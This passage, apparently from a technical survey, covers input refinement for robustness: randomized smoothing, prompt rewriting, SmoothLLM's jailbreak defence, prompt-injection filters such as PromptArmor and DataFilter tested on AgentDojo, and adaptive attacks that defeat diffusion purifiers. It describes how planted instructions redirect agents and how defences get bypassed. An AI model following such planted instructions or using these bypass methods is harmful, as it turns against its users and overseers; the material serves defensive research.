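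In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), using five votes instead of one within each round of smoothing raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. The paper explains that voting concentrates the predictions on the leading class. This strengthens right answers on easy images, but it would also strengthen a wrong answer that was already in the lead.

### Choosing the noise level

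More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured this tradeoff on CIFAR-10, using Carlini's method with an unchanged classifier. The column for r = 0 shows accuracy on unaltered images, with abstentions counted as errors.

| Noise level σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
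| 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 35.30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 28.58% | 11.22% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 19.34% | 10.30% | 4.89% |
| Chosen for each image | 68.34% | 41.28% | 29.01% | 19.85% | 7.62% | 3.54% |

Carlini and colleagues report 97.9% accuracy for this type of classifier without noise or voting. Accuracy on unaltered images is therefore about 11 points lower at the lowest noise level and about 50 points lower at the highest. The zeros reflect the number of copies, because with 10,000, even a unanimous vote at σ = 0.25 certifies a radius of only about 0.80.

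Some images tolerate more noise than others, which is a reason to choose σ separately for each one. However, the theorem assumes the same noise for the original and the altered image, and *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns that the guarantee may fail if an alteration can change the noise level. Sun and colleagues avoid this by using a second smoothed classifier to choose σ. This classifier certifies a radius within which its choice stays the same, and the final radius is the smaller of that radius and the main classifier's.

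This method produces certificates at both small and large radii, but a fixed σ of 0.5 is more accurate at every listed radius up to 1.5. Fine-tuning the classifier raised the method's certified accuracy at r = 0.5 to 45.27%, still below the 49.46% that fixed noise achieved without fine-tuning.

### Text and code

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words or program tokens, which don't change in small numerical steps. Adding it to the tokens' embeddings would give a radius, but that radius would not directly show how many tokens an attacker could change.

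*AdaptDel* (2025) instead makes copies by randomly deleting parts of the input, at a rate that can vary with the input. A simplified case shows why this can give a guarantee. Suppose each copy omits each token with 90% probability, independently of the others. If an attacker replaces one token, only 10% of the copies contain it, so at most 10% of the votes can change. The limit rises to 19% for two replacements and about 27% for three. A class with 75% of the votes would therefore keep its majority after any two replacements, but not necessarily after three. The classifier must still recognise the class from about a tenth of the tokens, which is more realistic for a long document than for a short sentence.

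Even a valid certificate of this kind can be unhelpful if a small edit changes the correct answer. Replacing `<` with `<=` in a loop condition can make a program read past the end of an array. If a vulnerability detector is certified to give the same answer after any one-token replacement, it must be wrong about either the original program or the edited one.

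## Rewriting text and prompts before a language model reads them

Prompt refinement is input refinement applied to text a language model is about to read. The text may be a user's question, the instructions that go with it, or a document from a search or an inbox.

Researchers rewrite a language model's input for three reasons. Some want better answers, so they make vague questions clearer. Some want consistent answers, so that two people who ask the same thing in different words get the same reply. Others want to remove hostile text, such as a sentence hidden in an email that tells the model to act against its user.

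Filtering also serves the third aim, but it rejects a suspicious input instead of changing it. Suppose an assistant has to summarise ten emails and one contains a hidden instruction. A filter blocks that email or stops the task. A refiner deletes the instruction and passes on the rest, so the user still gets a full summary if the refiner deletes the right sentence.

### Synonyms and paraphrases

The simplest refiner swaps words for synonyms. Rathnasuriya's plan, for example, would replace "happy" with "joyful" if that suits the base model better. It would choose among candidate wordings by their likelihood under a language model, which requires access to token probabilities. The later plan by Rathnasuriya and Yang would choose by a validity score instead, and would also reorder the constraints in a prompt. Neither plan includes results for prompts.

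Savolainen, Bastianelli and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of paraphrase in *TAPR*. In each test, a small model rewrote a short instruction, such as "Answer the question", and the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, then carried out the task with the new wording. They tested each rewriter before and after training it. During training, the rewriter earned a higher reward when judge models gave the final answer or the new prompt a higher rating. Training needs examples with known answers, but at run time the rewriter only needs to send text to the base model.

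| Rewriter | General questions | School arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 82.4% |
| Phi-4-mini, untrained | 48.8% | 11.9% |
| Phi-4-mini, trained | 59.2% | 83.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 58.3% | 74.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained | 62.2% | 82.8% |

The untrained rewriters hurt performance more than the trained ones improved it. For example, untrained Phi-4-mini expanded the original arithmetic prompt, the single word "SOLUTION", into a request for a Python function that adds up even numbers. Training prevented this, but the gains on arithmetic were at most 1.2 points. With 1,000 test questions and one training run for each rewriter, a difference that small may be due to chance.

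These experiments used one rewritten instruction for a whole data set, so a single bad rewrite spoiled every answer. In another run, a rewriter turned a request for news summaries into a request for a family-friendly joke, and the base model responded to every article with a joke. Savolainen and colleagues conclude that the gains are not yet consistent enough to make rewriting worthwhile. They tested only small models, and larger ones may rewrite more reliably.

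Other methods rewrite only the text that the instruction applies to. *Learning to Rewrite Prompts for Bootstrapping LLMs on Downstream Tasks* (2025) does this and filters the rewrites by their similarity to the original text, because rewriting does not always help. *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models* (2026) aims for stability by rewriting users' varied wording into equivalent, more accessible prompts, so that answer quality depends less on the user's skill at writing prompts.

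### Lost negations and added constraints

A similarity check can miss the most serious changes of meaning. Suppose a user asks, "Which drugs should not be taken with ibuprofen?" A rewrite that drops "not" keeps seven of the eight words and reverses the question. The faithful paraphrase "What medicines are unsafe to combine with ibuprofen?" keeps only two. A check based on shared words would score the dangerous version higher. Quantities cause the same problem, since "under 100 words" and "over 100 words" differ by one word.

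Rewriters also add constraints the user did not ask for. In the TAPR experiments, the most accurate prompt for general questions specified a paragraph of 50 to 75 words or three to five bullet points. Accuracy rose, but a user who wanted a one-word answer would have received a longer one. For summaries of scientific papers, the same trained model wrote a prompt that specified three to five sentences, and the average rating was 3.11 out of 5, compared with 3.18 for the plain instruction.

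Kotte (2026), in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, measured how often rewriting a query harms document search. Many systems run such a search first and give the results to a language model. Kotte instructed Ministral 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to rewrite each query more clearly before the search while preserving its intent. Kotte scored the results with nDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

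On 648 finance questions, rewriting lowered the average score from 0.500 to 0.448. Results got worse for 225 queries and better for 122. One user asked how to "transfer" stock into a retirement account, and the rewriter changed the word to "rollover", which the relevant document did not use. Another asked about form 1099, and the rewriter narrowed this to form 1099-NEC. A third rewrite turned a personal finance question into one about e-commerce platforms. In all three cases, the relevant documents dropped out of the top ten.

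Rewriting helped when the users' terms were out of date. On 50 questions about COVID-19, the score rose from 0.513 to 0.559, partly because the rewriter replaced "2019-nCOV" with the name most of the documents used. Even so, the results for 16 queries got worse.

Choosing the better version of every finance query would have raised the score only to 0.530. Kotte trained a classifier to predict which rewrites would do harm, but its AUC was 0.593, even though it used a signal from the relevant documents that would be unavailable in deployment. Using the classifier to decide when to rewrite gave a score of 0.499, no better than leaving every query alone. Stricter instructions helped more, as telling the rewriter to keep all technical terms and add no constraints reduced the share of queries it harmed from 35.3% to 23.6%.

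### Clarifying a specification before writing code

Descriptions of programming tasks can often be read in more than one way. One task in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) asks for a program that deletes the repeating connections in a graph. This could mean deleting every copy of a repeated connection or all but the first. An example in the description showed that every copy should be deleted, but DeepSeek-V3 kept the first copy in all 20 programs it wrote, so they were all wrong in the same way.

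SpecFix, the refiner that Jia and colleagues built, uses the generated programs to find out how the base model reads a description:

1. Generate 20 programs from the description.
2. Run them on test inputs and group those that behave alike.
3. If some groups pass all the examples in the description, choose the largest of these. Otherwise, take a program from the largest group and have the model repair it until it passes.
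4. Show the model the chosen and rejected programs, and ask for a minimal change to the description that leads to the chosen behaviour.
5. Generate 20 programs from the new description, and keep the change if they agree more with the examples and with each other.

SpecFix repeats this up to three times. For the graph task, it added the sentence "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input", and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote correct programs. The published algorithm accepts a change only if it increases agreement among the programs. As written, it would reject the graph repair, because the 20 programs already agreed completely. The real system presumably also accepts changes that leave agreement the same.

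The table shows the chance that one generated program passes all the hidden tests. In the "simple rewrite" column, the model itself classified each description as ambiguous or not and rewrote the ambiguous ones.

| Model | Benchmark | Original | Simple rewrite | SpecFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | HumanEval+ | 87.8% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| | MBPP+ | 79.4% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | HumanEval+ | 84.4% | 83.3% | 87.7% |
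| | MBPP+ | 79.2% | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | HumanEval+ | 82.0% | 80.1% | 87.6% |
| | MBPP+ | 78.2% | 76.0% | 80.6% |

The simple rewrite lowered accuracy in all six cases. In this way, GPT-4o rewrote 83% of the MBPP+ descriptions, most of which needed no change. SpecFix changed about a quarter of all descriptions and raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 points. The paper reports the gain as an absolute increase of 4.3%, but that figure matches the relative increase.

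Most of the improvement comes from the examples. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, accuracy rose by a relative 0.9% using only agreement among the programs, 4.2% using only the examples, and 6.8% using both. Since the chosen program already passes the examples, a system could return it without rewriting the description. None of the three other methods in the comparison does this, so it is unclear how much the rewriting adds. A clearer description can also help other models. Descriptions repaired by one model raised another's accuracy by a relative 9.6% on average, though DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse on HumanEval+ with repairs by the other two models.

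SpecFix can also rewrite a description to fit the wrong interpretation. The share of tasks that the model solved at least once in ten attempts fell in four of the six cases, for example from 84.9% to 82.7% for GPT-4o on MBPP+. In some tasks, the model's attempts had occasionally followed the right interpretation, but the new description ruled it out.

The method needs only text access to the model and a safe place to run programs, but it requires at least 20 extra programs for every task and up to 80 for a difficult one. It also can't recover a requirement that is missing from both the description and the examples.

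A model has to ask someone for details that a request leaves out. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models do this on 100 software projects based on real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000. A coding agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, played by another model that had the full requirements. The agent then had to build the software without further help. The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed all the acceptance tests on 67% of projects.

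Li and colleagues also gave two of the models the same projects without any questions, and with the full requirements from the start.

| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

These gains are far larger than SpecFix's because the answers add information that the original request lacked. The starting figures are low partly by design, since the tests require particular commands and output formats, and an agent that could not ask about them might fail even with a sensible program. The agents also did not always understand the answers they received. When Li and colleagues quizzed them afterwards, they gave wrong answers on 3 to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

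### Voting over altered prompts

*SmoothLLM* uses the idea of randomized smoothing to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a model to produce harmful content it would normally refuse to write. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) noticed that many jailbreaks depend on an exact string of characters and stop working when a few of them change. Their method makes several copies of the prompt, randomly replaces a small share of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A judge program labels each reply as harmful or harmless, and SmoothLLM returns a random reply from the majority.

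The method works with any model that accepts text, but it multiplies the number of calls by the number of copies. One well-known attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. With more than six copies, its success rate fell below 1%. The method also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters replaced, accuracy on everyday physical reasoning fell from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna and from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2.

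Numbers are especially vulnerable to character changes. A reader can still recognise "medicine" with one wrong letter, but changing one digit of "15 mg" gives a different dose. If 5% of characters change, about one copy in ten has a wrong digit in a two-digit number. Voting doesn't remove these copies because it only concerns whether the replies are harmful. About one reply in ten would therefore answer a question about the wrong dose.

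Robey and colleagues found a way to avoid most of the loss. If the replies to the altered copies are voted harmless, the system answers the original prompt instead of returning one of those replies. This version uses the altered copies only to validate the input, and its accuracy on a test of following instructions matched that of the undefended model.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) instead makes copies of the prompt that preserve its meaning, because changing characters at random reduces accuracy too much. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that methods of this kind need a second language model to paraphrase prompts or judge replies, and that this model adds computation and may itself need a defence. SmoothLLM's guarantee is also weaker than that of randomized smoothing, because it assumes that an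 attack fails once enough characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic version.

### Removing planted instructions from documents

Prompt injection means planting an instruction in material that a language model will read as data, such as a web page, an email or a CV. It is especially dangerous for agents, which can send messages or make payments. Two refiners from 2025 try to remove the planted text before the agent reads it.

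*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu et al., 2025) uses an existing language model, the guard, to check whether the data contains a planted instruction. If it does, the guard copies out the instruction and an ordinary program deletes it from the data. The copy may differ from the original in spacing or punctuation, so the program searches for the same words in the same order and allows any characters between them. This loose matching can also delete legitimate text, for instance if the instruction's first word also occurs earlier in the document.

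*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes DataFilter, a trained version of Llama-3.1-8B. The model receives the user's request and the data, and copies out the data without the planted instructions. It has no separate detection step. Its training examples included clean texts to copy exactly, and texts with a simulated injection, for which the correct output was the original text. DataFilter does not choose among several candidates or need access to the agent's weights.

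Wang and colleagues compared both with two detectors, PromptGuard and DataSentinel, on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. GPT-4o was the agent. The last column shows the success rate of the most effective of four standard attacks, none of which was designed to defeat these defences.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Highest attack success rate |
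|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 42.5% |
| PromptGuard (detects) | 71.1% | 35.7% |
| DataSentinel (detects) | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| PromptArmor (deletes) | 72.2% | 2.5% |
| DataFilter (rewrites) | 79.4% | 1.2% |

False alarms from DataSentinel cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by more than half. The agent completed two fewer of the 97 tasks with DataFilter, a difference that could be chance, and nine fewer with PromptArmor. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the highest attack success rate was 11.2% with PromptArmor and 2.0% with DataFilter.

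Shi and colleagues report better results for PromptArmor. With GPT-4.1 as both agent and guard, PromptArmor wrongly flagged only 0.56% of clean data and reduced attack success from 54.5% to zero. Under attack, the agent also completed 72.0% of its users' tasks instead of 64.3%, because it no longer followed the planted instructions. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild PromptArmor without the original code and changed its prompt, which may explain part of the difference. They also measured task completion without an attack, whereas Shi and colleagues report it only under attack. The models protected in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, so newer agents may have different attack success rates without a defense.

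The added time and expense can be small. Wang and colleagues estimate that DataFilter would add about 0.6 seconds to a 14-second task for GPT-5.1 and raise the task's price by 3.7%. They calculated these figures from published prices and speeds rather than by timing the system.

### Documents that contain real instructions

Documents can contain instructions that the user needs, such as the commands in an AgentDojo email titled "TODOs for the week". Wang and colleagues first trained a filter that did not receive the user's request. It blocked every attack on AgentDojo by deleting everything that looked like an instruction, but performance on ordinary tasks got worse. DataFilter receives the request so that it can keep relevant commands. It works badly when the request is very long, so developers may have to extract a short version for it.

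Knowing the user's request is not always enough to decide how to handle instructions in the data. If the user asks for a summary of the to-do list in the email, the refiner should keep the items and the agent should not act on them. If the user asks the agent to work through the list, the agent has to follow instructions from the email. Wang and colleagues assume that an agent should never follow instructions in its data, which rules out the second request. If an agent has to support such requests, the wording of an item alone cannot show whether the user would approve of it.

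### When the text misleads the rewriter

A language model that cleans or paraphrases a text has to read it first, so the text can affect the rewriter too, even without an attacker. Savolainen and colleagues found that their rewriter sometimes answered the original request instead of rewording it, so they required a fixed output format. Early versions of DataFilter deleted an injection and then invented a continuation of the document. Wang and colleagues added training texts that broke off abruptly to teach the filter to stop where the real data stopped.

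A model that is vulnerable as an agent can still be a good guard. GPT-4.1 often followed planted instructions while carrying out a task, but when Shi and colleagues asked it to look for them, it missed only 0.13% of contaminated data. However, the guard must be capable enough. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, flagged 63% of clean data. When it reasoned step by step first, it instead missed 76% of contaminated data. The 32-billion-weight version made almost no errors of either kind.

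The guard's accuracy also depends on how its instructions are worded. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of contaminated data when the prompt did not define prompt injection. With a definition, it missed 16%, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.06% to 11%. Evaluations also show that such defences can become much weaker when attackers adapt to them.

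## Attackers who know how the input is refined

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the refiner and targets the whole system instead of the base model alone. The aim is to make

ℓ(f(r(x + δ)), y)

as large as possible while keeping the alteration δ within the limit. Here r is the refiner, y is the true label and ℓ is the loss.

Even simple refiners can lose most of their value when attackers know about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression and added random noise on 60 web-shop pages of the kind that AI agents read. With JPEG compression, robust accuracy was 40.0% against attackers who did not know about the refiner and 8.3% against attackers who did. With random noise, the corresponding figures were 39.6% and 12.1%.

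Testing with a weak attack overestimates robust accuracy, and defenders cannot easily rule out that a stronger attack exists. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that one working attack is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed, while a defender has to show that no attack works. Certificates such as those from randomized smoothing show this for small alterations to the input, but most refiners have no such certificate.

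### How a weak refiner can pass a test

Most strong attacks follow gradients, so a refiner can pass a robustness test because its gradients are unusable. Suppose a refiner rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. Values of 45 and 46 both become 32, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction. But an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8, the usual limit, can raise 45 to 53, which the refiner rounds to 64. The refiner has turned a change of 8 into a change of 32, yet the system would still look robust when tested with a gradient attack.

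Evaluators deal with this by using the real refiner to produce the output and a smooth approximation of the refiner to compute the gradient. The simplest approximation assumes the refiner returns its input unchanged. This works well for blurring and compression, which change an image only slightly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that it works much less well for diffusion purifiers, which make larger changes even to clean images. A test that relies on this approximation can therefore make a diffusion purifier look more robust than it is.

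Long calculations can also make the gradient extremely small or large. The gradient through a purifier with 100 steps is a product of 100 factors. If each factor were 0.9, the product would be about 0.00003, and if each were 1.1, it would be almost 14,000. Storing all the intermediate results also takes a lot of memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) cites both problems, together with randomness, as reasons earlier attacks had failed against diffusion purifiers.

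Gradients can also be wrong because of a programming error. Some purifiers adjust the image by gradient descent on an objective L, so that each step computes

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η∇L(zₜ).

An attacker needs the derivative of zₜ₊₁ with respect to zₜ, which is I − η∇²L(zₜ), where I is the identity matrix. By default, the programming library PyTorch treats ∇L(zₜ) as a constant in this calculation, which removes the second term. The purifier still works normally, but the attack follows the wrong gradient.

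Wesego and Rooshenas found this error in tests of CLIPure, which purifies an image's internal representation. Correcting the gradients reduced the robust accuracy of its two versions from the reported 91.1% and 88.0% to 0.0%. They develop a competing purifier, but an accuracy of zero leaves little room for biased interpretation.

When a refiner is random, its gradient differs from run to run. Evaluators usually average it over many runs, because an average over too few is mostly noise. They can also fix the random numbers to find out how much of the protection comes from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) did this for diffusion purifiers and concluded that their protection comes mainly from randomness and that they can be weak at removing alterations.

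Some test results are warning signs in themselves. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists several:

- An attack that takes one step succeeds more often than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to the model's internals succeeds more often than one with access.
- Random alterations cause errors where gradient attacks find none.
- Raising the limit on the alteration does not raise the success rate.

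If there is no limit on how much an attacker can change the picture, they can replace all of it, so every attack should succeed. An attack that fails under this condition is faulty.

### Two rounds of re-testing

In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences that were accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and were supposed to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on unusable gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially.

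Several of the defences were refiners. The image transformations of Guo and colleagues had given the right class for 30 to 60% of attacked images when the attacker ignored them, but accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0% when the attacker accounted for them. PixelDefend's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70% in its original tests to 9%. Adversarial training, which does not hide gradients, kept 47% under the same limit.

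Croce and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2022 with nine newer defences that optimise something at run time. The original papers had overestimated the robust accuracy of all nine. Seven of the defences alter the input, and the table shows their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks that change the image by up to 8/255.

| How the defence alters the input | Reported | Re-tested | Same network without the defence |
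|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raises confidence in the first prediction | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Makes the outputs for two altered copies agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Takes one gradient step on a learned objective | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Lowers the score from a detector of attacks | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Restores image structure with a contrastive objective | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
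| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Three of these refiners made an adversarially trained network less robust than it was without them, although two of the drops were only one or two points. A fourth defence, which changes the model instead of the input, also reduced robustness. The generative purifier in the last row helped most, but its robustness fell to half the reported figure when Croce and colleagues computed its real gradient and averaged it over 200 runs.

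The defence in the second row shows how a refiner can score well without changing any of the model's predictions. It adjusts the image to make the model more confident in whatever it already predicts. This can't correct a wrong prediction, but it hides the small changes in confidence that many attacks rely on. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the predicted label, the defended and undefended networks had the same robust accuracy.

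Another overestimate came from the attack software AutoAttack, which returns the original image when it fails to find a harmful alteration. Some researchers had run it on the network without the defence, then tested the defence on the images it returned. Most of those images were unaltered because the network was already adversarially trained.

### One purifier under several attacks

DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, has undergone more of these tests than most refiners. The table shows its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with alterations of up to 8/255.

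| Source of the result | Attack | What counts as a correct answer | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | approximates the purifier's gradient | one run | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | one run | 70.64% |
| Wesego and Rooshenas | PGD with averaged gradients | one set of runs | 51.25% |
| *ADBM* | PGD with full gradients and many random draws | purified image | 45.83% |
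| Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *DiffHammer* | DiffHammer | average over ten runs | 42.54% |
| Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak* | AutoAttack with corrected gradients | majority of ten runs | 39.45% |

These studies use different classifiers and settings. Wesego and Rooshenas report both 81.40% and 51.25% in the comparisons they published with their purifier TARO, but DiffPure's clean accuracy is 89.02% in one comparison and 91.41% in the other. They mention re-implementing only one of the older methods, AAOpt, so the DiffPure figures probably come from earlier papers.

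The 2024 paper on the DiffHammer attack gives a cleaner comparison because Wang and colleagues ran several attacks on the same 512 images and classifier. They purified each image ten times. The table gives the share of correct answers over all ten runs, then the share of images classified correctly in every run. LM is a purifier that optimises the image with a diffusion model, as TARO does.

| Attack | DiffPure | LM |
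|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98%, 76.56% | 87.77%, 74.61% |
| Approximates the purifier's gradient | 70.74%, 36.72% | 55.27%, 27.54% |
| PGD with averaged full gradients | 52.73%, 31.05% | 17.99%, 9.38% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54%, 22.66% | 16.15%, 8.01% |

The choice of attack alone lowered DiffPure's average from 70.74% to 42.54%.

TARO also did worse when its developers attacked it more thoroughly. In their main test, the attack used a one-step approximation of the gradient through the optimisation, and TARO-2, the version with two noise levels, had 88.27% robust accuracy. This fell to 71.09% when the attack used the gradient through the whole optimisation. The second test used only 128 images, so its margin of error is about 8 points, but the drop of 17 points is about twice that.

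### Submitting the same image again

A random refiner can give different answers to the same image, so an attacker may succeed by trying again. If an altered image fools the system with probability p on each run, the chance of at least one success in M independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴹ.

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.1, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Testing each image only once misses this risk. Wang and colleagues found that 46.3% of the attacked images fooled DiffPure on some runs but not on others.

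How much this matters depends on the application. Wang and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that allows five login attempts, only one of which has to succeed. They recommend testing each image at least as many times as an attacker could submit it. A spam filter may allow unlimited attempts. If a system stores and reuses its first answer to each image, an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an identical copy.

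DiffHammer also addresses a weakness in averaging gradients. Suppose that raising a pixel value would fool the classifier in half of the random runs, and lowering it would do so in the other half. The average gradient is then close to zero and the search stalls, even though either change would work half the time. DiffHammer instead looks for the largest group of runs in which a single alteration could fool the classifier, and concentrates on those runs.

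Kassis and colleagues dispute the need for a specialized attack such as DiffHammer. They found errors in how earlier studies, including DiffHammer, computed gradients through diffusion purifiers. Some averaged over too few runs, some used slightly different time steps when calculating the gradient, and some left out part of the input's influence. With corrected gradients, ordinary AutoAttack did about as well as DiffHammer against DiffPure and better against GDMP, a purifier that also uses the input to guide the denoising.

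Their tests used 256 images and ten purified copies of each. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 17.19% if a single wrong copy counted as a failure. This rule is harsh because the attack checks ten copies at every step and stops at the first error, which allows up to 1,000 chances for an error over 100 steps. In a presentation of the work, Kassis acknowledges that counting the worst of several copies understates robustness.

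A majority vote over the copies makes occasional errors matter much less. If an alteration fools each run 20% of the time, the chance of at least one error in ten runs is 89%, but the chance that more than half are wrong is about 0.6%. Voting stops helping when the attack fools most runs. With majority voting, DiffPure had 39.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and GDMP had 16.8%. On ImageNet, with alterations of up to 4/255, DiffPure had about 30 to 33%, depending on the classifier.

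Correcting the gradients had the largest effect on MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The original tests left out the gradient through that guidance and reported robust accuracies of 92.67% and 92.26% for two classifiers. Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% and 27.73% with majority voting over 128 copies.

### Whether attacks steer the diffusion model

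The usual argument for purification is that a diffusion model returns an attacked image to the natural ones, where the classifier is reliable. Kassis and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack defeats this by steering the diffusion model itself. Let Q(x) be the chance that the system gives a wrong answer to input x, and let x̂ be a purified image. Their proof writes the attacker's gradient as

∇Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong | x̂) ∇ₓ p(x̂ | x) dx̂.

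The classifier's chance of error on a particular purified image, P(wrong | x̂), does not depend on the purifier's input x, so the attacker can only change p(x̂ | x), the probability that the purifier produces that image. A successful attack therefore makes the purifier more likely to produce images that the classifier gets wrong.

This is a useful way to describe the attack, but the equation would hold for any random refiner placed in front of a classifier. It doesn't show how far an attacker can shift the probabilities within a given limit, or whether the resulting images are unnatural rather than natural images of another class. Kassis and colleagues also describe the attacker as adjusting the diffusion model's parameters, although its weights stay fixed throughout. The measured drops in accuracy are stronger evidence against purification than the theorem is.

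### A different limit on the alteration

Kassis and colleagues also tested an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels. Random noise hides these changes less well than it hides abrupt changes to single pixels. The attack limits the perceptual difference between the original and altered images, as measured by a neural network called LPIPS, instead of limiting the change in each pixel value to 8 steps. The limit came from earlier research on changes that people do not notice.

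Even with majority voting, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. Wesego and Rooshenas obtained 0.0% for a DiffPure variant on CIFAR-10, in three trials of 64 images each. The attacker was allowed different changes in these tests, so the results don't mean that DiffPure's robust accuracy at 8/255 is zero. They do matter for deployment, because a real attacker only has to keep the change inconspicuous and has no reason to stay within a benchmark's limit.

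### The case for the defenders

Some newer purifiers did well in their developers' own adaptive tests. Wesego and Rooshenas combined TARO with AAOpt's learned model of adversarial alterations. The combination kept 87.50% robust accuracy when the attack followed the whole optimisation, and 90.10% under the perceptual attack. When they removed a shortcut in TARO's code to check whether it was hiding gradients, robust accuracy fell by only one or two points.

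These checks are better than those behind many earlier claims, but the samples were small, with 128 images in the first test and 64 per trial in the second. The attack on the whole optimisation, supposedly the stronger one, also did not always do more damage. One version of Score-Opt had 64.96% robust accuracy in the main comparison and 74.22% under this attack. Different settings or the small sample could explain the difference, but the second attack may also not have been working at full strength.

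Results for similar methods are another reason to wait for independent tests. The TARO comparison lists LM with a robust accuracy of 71.68%, but Wang and colleagues measured 16.15% with the same type of classifier. LM's clean accuracy was almost identical in the two studies, so the difference in robust accuracy probably comes from the attack.

Adaptive attacks also take a lot of computation. An attack with 100 steps and ten purified copies per step requires 1,000 purifications for one image, plus the work of computing gradients. This could deter someone who needs to alter millions of images, but not someone who needs one image to get past a login. The amount of computation required is also falling. DiffHammer came close to its best results within 10 to 30 steps, and it calculates the full gradient through the purifier only once per step.

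Heavy computation also makes defences harder to test. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) left one purifier out of its adaptive tests because each evaluation needed three passes through a diffusion model. A slow refiner can therefore keep a reputation for robustness partly because few people have the computing power to attack it properly.

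Many real attackers don't have the refiner's weights or even know that it exists. Against attacks aimed at the classifier alone, DiffPure was about as accurate as on clean images. An attack can also fail if the attacker guesses the wrong refiner. In Wesego and Rooshenas's tests, the combination of TARO and AAOpt correctly classified 94.7% of the images that had reduced the DiffPure variant's accuracy to 0.0%.

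Secrecy is a weak basis for security, especially when a refiner uses a publicly available diffusion model. An attacker who can submit images and see the model's predictions may not need the weights, as the label-only attack by Croce and colleagues showed. A developer who relies on limited access should test the system against attackers with that level of access and not present the result as robustness to an attacker who knows everything.

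### Compared with adversarial training

Adversarial training is the natural alternative to refining inputs. An adversarially trained network without random steps gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting an image doesn't help an attacker. In the TARO comparison, three adversarially trained networks had robust accuracies of 65 to 66% on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. DiffPure, used with a standard network of the same design, had a lower robust accuracy of 51.25%, but its clean accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 88 to 89% for the adversarially trained networks.

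TARO-2 scores 71.09% under the more thorough attack, so given the margin of error, it might be no more robust than the adversarially trained networks. The 88.27% from the less thorough attack made it look far better. Combining TARO-2 with AAOpt still gives a much higher score than adversarial training, at 87.50%, but like adversarial training, it depends on examples of attacks.

Wang and colleagues tested whether putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained network offers the benefits of both. They used two such networks, AWP and TRADES. The table shows the lowest accuracy from four attacks, first as an average over ten runs and then as the share of images classified correctly in all ten.

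| Refiner | AWP | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 53.1% |
| DiffPure | 51.8%, 35.2% | 49.3%, 31.8% |
| GDMP | 58.3%, 45.7% | 51.6%, 41.4% |
| LM | 56.5%, 40.4% | 53.1%, 39.3% |

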